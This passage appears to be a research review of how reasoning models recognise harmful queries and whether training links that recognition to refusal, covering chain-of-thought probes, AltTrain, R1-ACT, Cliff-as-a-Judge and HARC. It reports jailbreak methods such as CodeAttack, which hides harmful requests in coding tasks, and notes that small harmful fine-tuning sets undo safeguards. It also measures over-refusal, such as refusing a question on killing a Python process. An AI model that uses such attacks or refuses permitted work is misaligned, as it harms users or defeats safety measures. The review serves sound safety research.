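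Researchers can also look for recognition in the answer itself. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) divides harmful answers by whether they explicitly acknowledge the harm. An answer that gives usable help counts as harmful even if it contains warnings or refusal phrases. The paper cautions that these labels don't show whether the model recognised the harm internally. The labels also put all refusals in one category, so they don't separate genuine refusals from blind ones.

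### Predicting the answer from the chain of thought

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) trained outcome probes on the s1.1 models and two R1 distillations. It used only harmful queries, so the probes could not score well just by telling harmful queries from harmless ones.

The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. The benchmarks' automated evaluators labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer hidden state at the end of a sentence, reduced to 50 dimensions. They tested it on queries that were not in its training data.

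The study compared the probe with people and language models that read the chain of thought. Seven graduate students judged 60 examples. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.52 at identifying safe answers and an accuracy of 76%, while the others averaged 0.57 and 78%. As many as 75% of the answers in this research were unsafe, so always guessing "unsafe" might have been about as accurate. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had a higher F1 than both groups of students and GPT-4.1.

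The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on the full datasets. The baseline guesses "safe" at random, as often as safe answers occur in the training data.

| Model and queries | Baseline | Best text-based method | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongREJECT | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongREJECT | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
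| s1.1-32B, StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-7B, StrongREJECT | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| R1-8B, StrongREJECT | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

F1 tends to rise with the share of safe answers. Judging by the baseline, that share is about 45% for s1.1-32B and 14% for s1.1-14B, so the high score for s1.1-32B doesn't show that larger models are easier to predict.

The probe's advantage is also less certain for the R1 distillations. Chan and colleagues report a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. By this measure, a text classifier did better than the probe for R1-8B (61.1 against 54.2) and about equally well for R1-7B (53.2 against 52.7).

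Recognition stated in the chain of thought was a poor guide to the answer. The text-based methods included classifiers that predicted an unsafe answer whenever the chain of thought was harmful, and for s1.1-7B these had an F1 of only 51 to 59. A chain of thought can contain harmful material before a refusal, or objections to the request before a compliant answer, as with the sexist email. Several of the students had looked for words such as "illegal" and found no consistent connection with the outcome.

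For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 was about 50 before any thinking and rose almost linearly to between 75 and 80 by the end of thinking. The probe could already partly predict the answer at the end of the query, which agrees with the first-token probe of Ri and colleagues, but much of the predictive information appeared later. In the R1 distillations, the F1 levelled off partway through thinking.

### The effect of pooling and mixed test data

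Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted harmful responses from the hidden states of the query and the chain of thought together. In the first version of their paper, how well this worked depended on how they combined the hidden states across tokens. For Qwen3-8B, taking the largest value of each coordinate gave an AUC of 0.945, using only the last token gave 0.511, and averaging gave 0.336.

The last of these figures suggests a mismatch between training and test data rather than a missing signal, because reversing the scores would raise the AUC from 0.336 to 0.664. In the revised version, averaging over tokens gives a mean AUC of 0.913 and taking the maximum gives 0.925, so the choice between them matters little. Both do much better than using only the last token, which gives 0.720.

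The researchers also compared probes trained on existing texts, which a dataset had labelled harmful or harmless, with probes trained on the models' own responses. In the first version, the AUCs for predicting a harmful response were 0.944 to 0.966 for probes trained on the dataset's labels and 0.957 to 0.971 for those trained on the models' responses. Probes that had learned only to detect harm therefore predicted the response almost as well as probes that had learned from the models' actual responses.

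This is weaker evidence that recognition predicts the response than it seems, because the test set contained both harmful and harmless prompts. Harmless prompts rarely lead to harmful responses, so a harm detector can have a high AUC without distinguishing the harmful prompts a model fulfils from those it refuses. The example with 100 queries of each kind shows how large this effect can be. An AUC for the harmful prompts alone would show whether the detector makes that distinction.

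The comparison with a language model that read the chain of thought also overstates the probes' advantage. That model gave a one-word binary verdict, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, which was 84% for R1-8B. The probes give continuous scores, which can have a much higher AUC than balanced accuracy. In the paper's layer-by-layer results, for example, one probe had an AUC of 0.943 and a balanced accuracy of 88.5%.

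### What an outcome probe may detect

An outcome probe can succeed without detecting harmfulness, for example by detecting the query's topic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as harassment and hate, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. With only harmful prompts in the data, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 for a control with shuffled labels.

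Topic can predict the response well. A classifier that scored each request only by the compliance rate for its kind of harm, out of Bugaud's seven, would predict assistance with an AUC of 0.78, based on the rates in the earlier table. All of these requests are harmful, and the score would include no information about whether a model recognised the harm.

The probe may also detect a tendency to refuse that is separate from harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson found that the two signals were almost perpendicular in GPT-OSS-20B (cosine 0.16). Late in the chain of thought, the probe may simply detect that the model has begun to plan an answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship they found may not be causal.

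Mishra and colleagues tried to separate a model's own recognition from properties of the query. They tested whether a score still predicted refusal after accounting for harm and for the responses of other developers' models. Even scores that used none of the model's activations could pass this test. They also used a stricter test, based on disagreements within 78 pairs of models. When one model refuses a query and the other answers it, a score that depends only on the query is the same for both, so it can't predict which model refused. A harm score that could predict this would have to reflect something specific to each model. Researchers would still need to change the hidden state to show that it affects the response.

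## Training models to act on what they recognise

If a reasoning model already recognises harmful queries and only fails to act on that recognition, a little training that links recognition to refusal should make it safe. Several methods have sharply reduced compliance with harmful queries using about a thousand training examples. However, training a model simply to refuse, without assessing harm, can work about as well, so these results don't establish that the improvement comes from the model's existing ability to recognise harm.

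### AltTrain

After their detection experiment, In and colleagues presented a training method called AltTrain. R1 usually reasons by restating the problem and then solving it, and AltTrain inserts an assessment of harm between these two steps.

The researchers drew about 900 harmful queries and 100 harmless ones at random from the SafeChain dataset and assembled a chain of thought for each. Each chain begins with the first sentence of R1's own reasoning, followed by a sentence from GPT-4o on whether the query is harmful and why. If the query is harmful, the example ends with a fixed sentence to the effect that no further consideration is necessary, and no answer is included. If it is harmless, the rest of R1's reasoning and its answer follow. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples takes about an hour on one graphics card.

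In et al. compared AltTrain with three other training sets of about the same size. SafeChain consists of R1 responses that passed a safety filter. STAR-1 contains reasoning about written safety policies. DirectRefusal replaces the reasoning with a short statement such as "I should not answer this question". The table gives average compliance (%) over six sets of harmful queries, four of them jailbreaks, with over-refusal on XSTest in brackets.

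| Model | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | DirectRefusal | AltTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 69.8 (2.0) | 56.8 (2.8) | 18.8 (64.0) | 7.5 (72.4) | 4.5 (69.6) |
| R1-7B | 82.2 (0) | 71.3 (0.4) | 21.3 (30.0) | 6.8 (29.2) | 14.3 (31.6) |
| R1-8B | 83.5 (0.4) | 76.5 (0.8) | 17.6 (21.2) | 10.6 (18.8) | 4.8 (14.0) |
| R1-14B | 78.8 (0.8) | 74.1 (0) | 19.1 (10.4) | 11.5 (14.8) | 6.4 (20.8) |
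| R1-32B | 82.5 (0) | 76.6 (0) | 22.6 (9.6) | 6.7 (15.6) | 3.7 (11.2) |

AltTrain greatly reduced compliance at every size. It also reduced compliance in the s1 models, from 86.4% to 19.4% at 3 billion parameters and from 89.7% to 6.7% at 14 billion. In 40 conversations that escalated towards a harmful request over several turns, the untrained R1 models complied in 21, the STAR-1 models in 9 and the AltTrain models in 6.

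Training on SafeChain had little effect, with the full set of 40,000 examples reducing R1-8B's compliance only to 71.6%. In and colleagues attribute this to the examples keeping R1's original reasoning structure. But SafeChain may instead contain too few refusals to teach a model to refuse, since a response can pass a safety filter without being a refusal.

### Refusal without an assessment

DirectRefusal, which has no assessment step, reduced compliance to between 6.7% and 11.5%. On R1-7B, it led to less compliance and slightly less over-refusal than AltTrain. On R1-14B, it led to more compliance but less over-refusal. AltTrain did better on both measures for the other three models.

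AltTrain's clearest advantage is that it preserves reasoning ability. DirectRefusal lowered R1-7B's average score on four mathematics and coding tests from 72.6 to 55.8, while AltTrain lowered it to 69.5. Over two-thirds of DirectRefusal's drop came from the coding test, where the score fell from 77.4 to 31.1. In the other R1 models, DirectRefusal lowered the average by between 0.3 and 4 points.

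Training can therefore greatly reduce compliance without a written assessment. Recognition could still play a part, because a model trained on DirectRefusal has to distinguish the queries it refuses from those it answers, and it may use information already in its hidden states to do so. Except at 1.5 billion parameters, these models answered most of XSTest's harmless queries, so they had not learned to refuse everything.

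The small amount of training is, by itself, weak evidence that the training works by linking recognition to refusal. Zhao and colleagues needed only 50 to 400 examples to make models accept harmful instructions, so a small dataset can make models refuse either more or less often. A stronger test would include harmful queries that the model does not recognise as harmful. If the training works by linking recognition to refusal, it should do little to increase refusal of those queries.

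### What the assessment step adds

In and colleagues also trained models on versions of the dataset with one part removed or reworded. Removing the assessment raised compliance from 14.3% to 31.5% in R1-7B and from 4.8% to 15.6% in R1-8B. Training without it still produced about 75% of the reduction achieved with the full dataset in R1-7B and 86% in R1-8B.

Compliance alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at telling queries apart or just refuses more of everything. The bell-curve model used earlier for probes can help to separate these effects. If every response that doesn't comply counts as a refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless queries is:

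d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful queries refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless queries refused)

With AltTrain, R1-8B refuses 95.2% of harmful queries and 14% of harmless ones, so d′ is 1.66 − (−1.08) = 2.74. A model that only lowers its threshold for refusing keeps the same d′. The table shows d′ calculated the same way from the published rates, with compliance first and over-refusal in brackets.

| Training data | R1-7B | d′ | R1-8B | d′ |
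|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 (0) | undefined | 83.5 (0.4) | 1.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 6.8 (29.2) | 2.0 | 10.6 (18.8) | 2.1 |
| AltTrain | 14.3 (31.6) | 1.5 | 4.8 (14.0) | 2.7 |
| AltTrain without the assessment | 31.5 (18.8) | 1.4 | 15.6 (19.8) | 1.9 |
| AltTrain without the opening sentence | 1.7 (20.4) | 2.9 | 1.6 (14.0) | 3.2 |
| AltTrain with the fixed sentence reworded | 12.5 (20.4) | 2.0 | 5.6 (10.4) | 2.8 |
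| AltTrain with 3,000 examples | 10.4 (2.4) | 3.2 | 4.7 (2.4) | 3.7 |

In R1-8B, the assessment seems to help. Without it, the separation is hardly better than before training, so most of the reduction in compliance came from refusing more of everything. The benefit is unclear in R1-7B, where rewording a single sentence changed the separation more than removing the assessment did.

The opening sentence made both models less safe. In and colleagues kept it to protect reasoning ability. Without it, R1-8B's reasoning score fell from 59.8 to 56.3, but R1-7B's rose by a point.

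Some of the remaining errors occur because the model's written assessment of the query is wrong and its response follows that assessment. The trained 7-billion-parameter model judged the question about killing a Python process to be potentially harmful and refused it. It also judged that a request to generate and store chlorine gas "for educational purposes" was not harmful, and addressed it. These are selected examples, but they suggest that training can make responses match the written assessment without making the assessment reliable.

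### The balance of harmful and harmless examples

The number of harmless examples had a larger effect than the assessment step. These are the results for AltTrain as In and colleagues varied that number:

| Harmless examples | R1-7B: complied (over-refused) | R1-8B: complied (over-refused) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 (84.4) | 1.6 (84.8) |
| 10 | 5.6 (78.0) | 2.1 (52.0) |
| 50 | 11.2 (51.6) | 3.7 (25.2) |
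| 100 | 14.3 (31.6) | 4.8 (14.0) |
| 500 | 73.4 (2.0) | 73.8 (0.8) |

With 500 harmless examples, the models were almost as compliant as before training. This is surprising if the training only has to link a verdict to a response, because the harmful examples still demonstrated that link. The harmless examples may have outweighed the short harmful ones because each contains a full chain of thought and an answer, so 500 of them would make up most of the training text.

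Enlarging the whole dataset to 3,000 examples worked much better. It cut over-refusal to 2.4% in both models with no increase in compliance. A thousand examples had therefore been enough to make the models refuse, but not selectively. In and colleagues suggest that a wider range of examples helps a model calibrate its assessments. The additional examples may have helped the models use what they already recognised, or taught them this dataset's particular boundary between harmful and harmless.

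### An earlier account of the same method

*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed almost the same training method as the 2026 paper, but with a different explanation. It argues that reasoning models store enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it during reasoning, while the 2026 paper attributes the problem to the structure of the reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the R1-ACT dataset as 859 harmful and 100 harmless samples with the same three steps.

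The two papers are not independent evidence. Four R1 models appear in both, and the trained version of each has the same score in both papers on every mathematics and coding test, so these are probably the same trained models under two names.

The main evidence for the activation account came from prompting. When the researchers told the models to determine whether an instruction was harmful before responding, average compliance on StrongREJECT and a set of jailbreaks fell from 80.2% to 54.6% in R1-7B and from 82.7% to 51.0% in R1-8B. Asking a model to judge harmfulness first can therefore change its response without any training. But the models still complied with about half of the harmful queries, and the later paper cites a similar result as evidence that prompting is not enough.

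The earlier paper also tested refusal training with no reasoning structure. This reduced compliance with harmful queries to 3.3% in R1-7B and 2.1% in R1-8B, compared with 17.1% and 9.8% for the full method. However, the models also failed to comply with 45.2% and 34.8% of XSTest's harmless queries, compared with 30.4% and 12% for the full method. In both papers, models learned to refuse without writing an assessment. Adding the assessment mainly improved reasoning scores and, in some models, reduced over-refusal.

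GPT-4o wrote the assessments, which also complicates the claim that the training activates a model's own knowledge. The method doesn't depend on GPT-4o, since using Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen2.5-72B instead gave similar results, with R1-8B complying with 9.4% and 9.6% of harmful queries respectively. But all three models are much larger than R1-8B, and the training may have passed on some of their judgement. Researchers could test this by training each model on assessments it wrote itself.

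### Choosing examples by the size of the refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues used the refusal cliff, the drop in the refusal score at the end of the thinking, to choose training examples. If the drop means that a model is suppressing an intention to refuse, the queries with the largest drops should be the most useful for repairing it. For each query, they calculated:

misalignment score = refusal score on the plateau − refusal score at the end

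If the refusal score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the misalignment score is 0.7. A method called Cliff-as-a-Judge selected the 700 examples with the highest scores, about 1.7%, from a safety training set of 40,000. The table gives the percentage of responses that a guard model classified as harmful.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, R1-8B | JailbreakBench, R1-7B | WildJailbreak, R1-8B | WildJailbreak, R1-7B |
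|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,616 chosen by a guard model | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the improvement, although the rates are still two to six times as high as with the full set. It lowered each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 1 point, compared with 2 to 2.5 points for the full set.

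The comparison lacks a random set of 700 examples. AltTrain's harmful queries came from a random draw of about 900, so random examples might have worked just as well. The results support the finding that a small dataset is enough, but they provide little evidence that the cliff identifies the most useful examples or reflects a suppressed intention to refuse. The benchmarks also didn't include harmless queries that models tend to refuse, so over-refusal may have increased undetected.

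### Training on the two directions

*HARC* (July 2026) tests the proposed link more directly, in instruction-tuned models. Its training method acts on the harmfulness and refusal directions in the hidden states. For a harmful prompt, p_harm is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. Similarly, p_ref compares the last token of the template with the refusal direction. With a chosen margin m, the training minimises:

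loss on a harmful prompt = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0 for the harm signal plus 0.4 for the refusal signal. The harm signal is already above m, so the training raises only the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down. The method also applies these losses to the first 32 tokens of the response, trains the model to produce refusals, and penalises changes to its responses to harmless prompts.

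The researchers compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same examples. The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, the success rate of one of them (CodeAttack), and the over-refusal rate on two datasets, all as percentages.

| Model and training | Jailbreaks, average | CodeAttack | XSTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
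| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

HARC reduced jailbreak success while lowering over-refusal in three of the four comparisons with models that had not received HARC training. This is better evidence that the training links recognising harm to refusing than a fall in compliance alone. RepBend, another method that alters hidden states during training, reduced jailbreak success in Qwen2.5-7B to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless query in both datasets.

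CodeAttack provides the kind of test that DirectRefusal and AltTrain lack. It hides a harmful request inside a programming task, and the resulting hidden states in the untrained models show almost no signal along either direction. HARC reduced the attack's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34% in Qwen, far less than for the other attacks. The researchers explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal but cannot create one. A small reduction is what we would expect if the training links recognition to refusal, although the success rate fell further in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

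The evidence that HARC makes refusal depend on harmfulness has two weaknesses. The loss has a separate term for each direction, so training could raise both signals without linking them. Plain fine-tuning also lacked HARC's penalty for changing responses to harmless prompts, which could partly explain why HARC over-refuses less. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can undo HARC's effect with about 160 harmful examples.

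### Existing defences on other reasoning models

Ri and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B with six published methods, including STAR-1 and R1-ACT. They tested the retrained models on the same prompts they had used to compare thinking on and off. The table gives compliance with the harmful prompts for three of the models, with over-refusal in brackets (%). ThinkSafe trains a model on safety reasoning the model wrote itself.

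| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | R1-ACT | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 (6.0) | 41.0 (45.5) | 57.0 (37.8) | 30.9 (44.6) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 (38.5) | 35.8 (45.3) | 53.5 (39.2) | 40.8 (40.8) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 (44.9) | 71.7 (14.8) | 54.6 (46.7) | 18.8 (52.3) |

None of the 24 combinations of model and method reduced both kinds of error. Most increased over-refusal, although STAR-1 reduced it in GPT-OSS. R1-ACT increased both errors in every model except Qwen3-8B, where compliance with harmful prompts fell but over-refusal rose. After R1-ACT training, GPT-OSS no longer refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones (45.4% and 46.7%, respectively).

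R1-ACT uses essentially the same method as AltTrain, so these results show that AltTrain's success doesn't always generalise. The harder prompts can't fully explain the difference. When In and colleagues tested jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the main source of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts, AltTrain reduced R1-8B's compliance from 90.8% to 21.2%. The models' earlier training may matter more. GPT-OSS already reasons about safety policies, and training it on short assessments in another style could disrupt that reasoning without replacing it.

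Reminders during the model's thinking had a similar drawback. One method interrupts the model to ask whether the request involves potentially harmful content. In Phi-4-Reasoning, this lowered compliance with harmful requests from 47.3% to 33.3% but raised over-refusal of harmless ones from 38.5% to 70.4%.

Ri and colleagues also examined whether training made the written thinking matter more to the response. STAR-1 and a related method, SafeKey, train on reasoning from sources other than the model itself. They made the outcome harder to predict from the first thinking token, lowering the AUC by 0.11, but did not consistently increase the number of times the thinking changed course in a way that affected the response. ThinkSafe and another method that uses the model's own reasoning left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before and reduced the number of such changes.

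Ri and colleagues left R1-ACT out of this analysis because it had failed as a defence, so it remains unknown whether its written assessment controls the response. Researchers could test this by replacing the assessment in a trained model's thinking with its opposite. If the model then refused harmless queries and fulfilled harmful ones, its response would depend on the written assessment. If it mostly responded as before, the training would have taught it to refuse without relying on the assessment.
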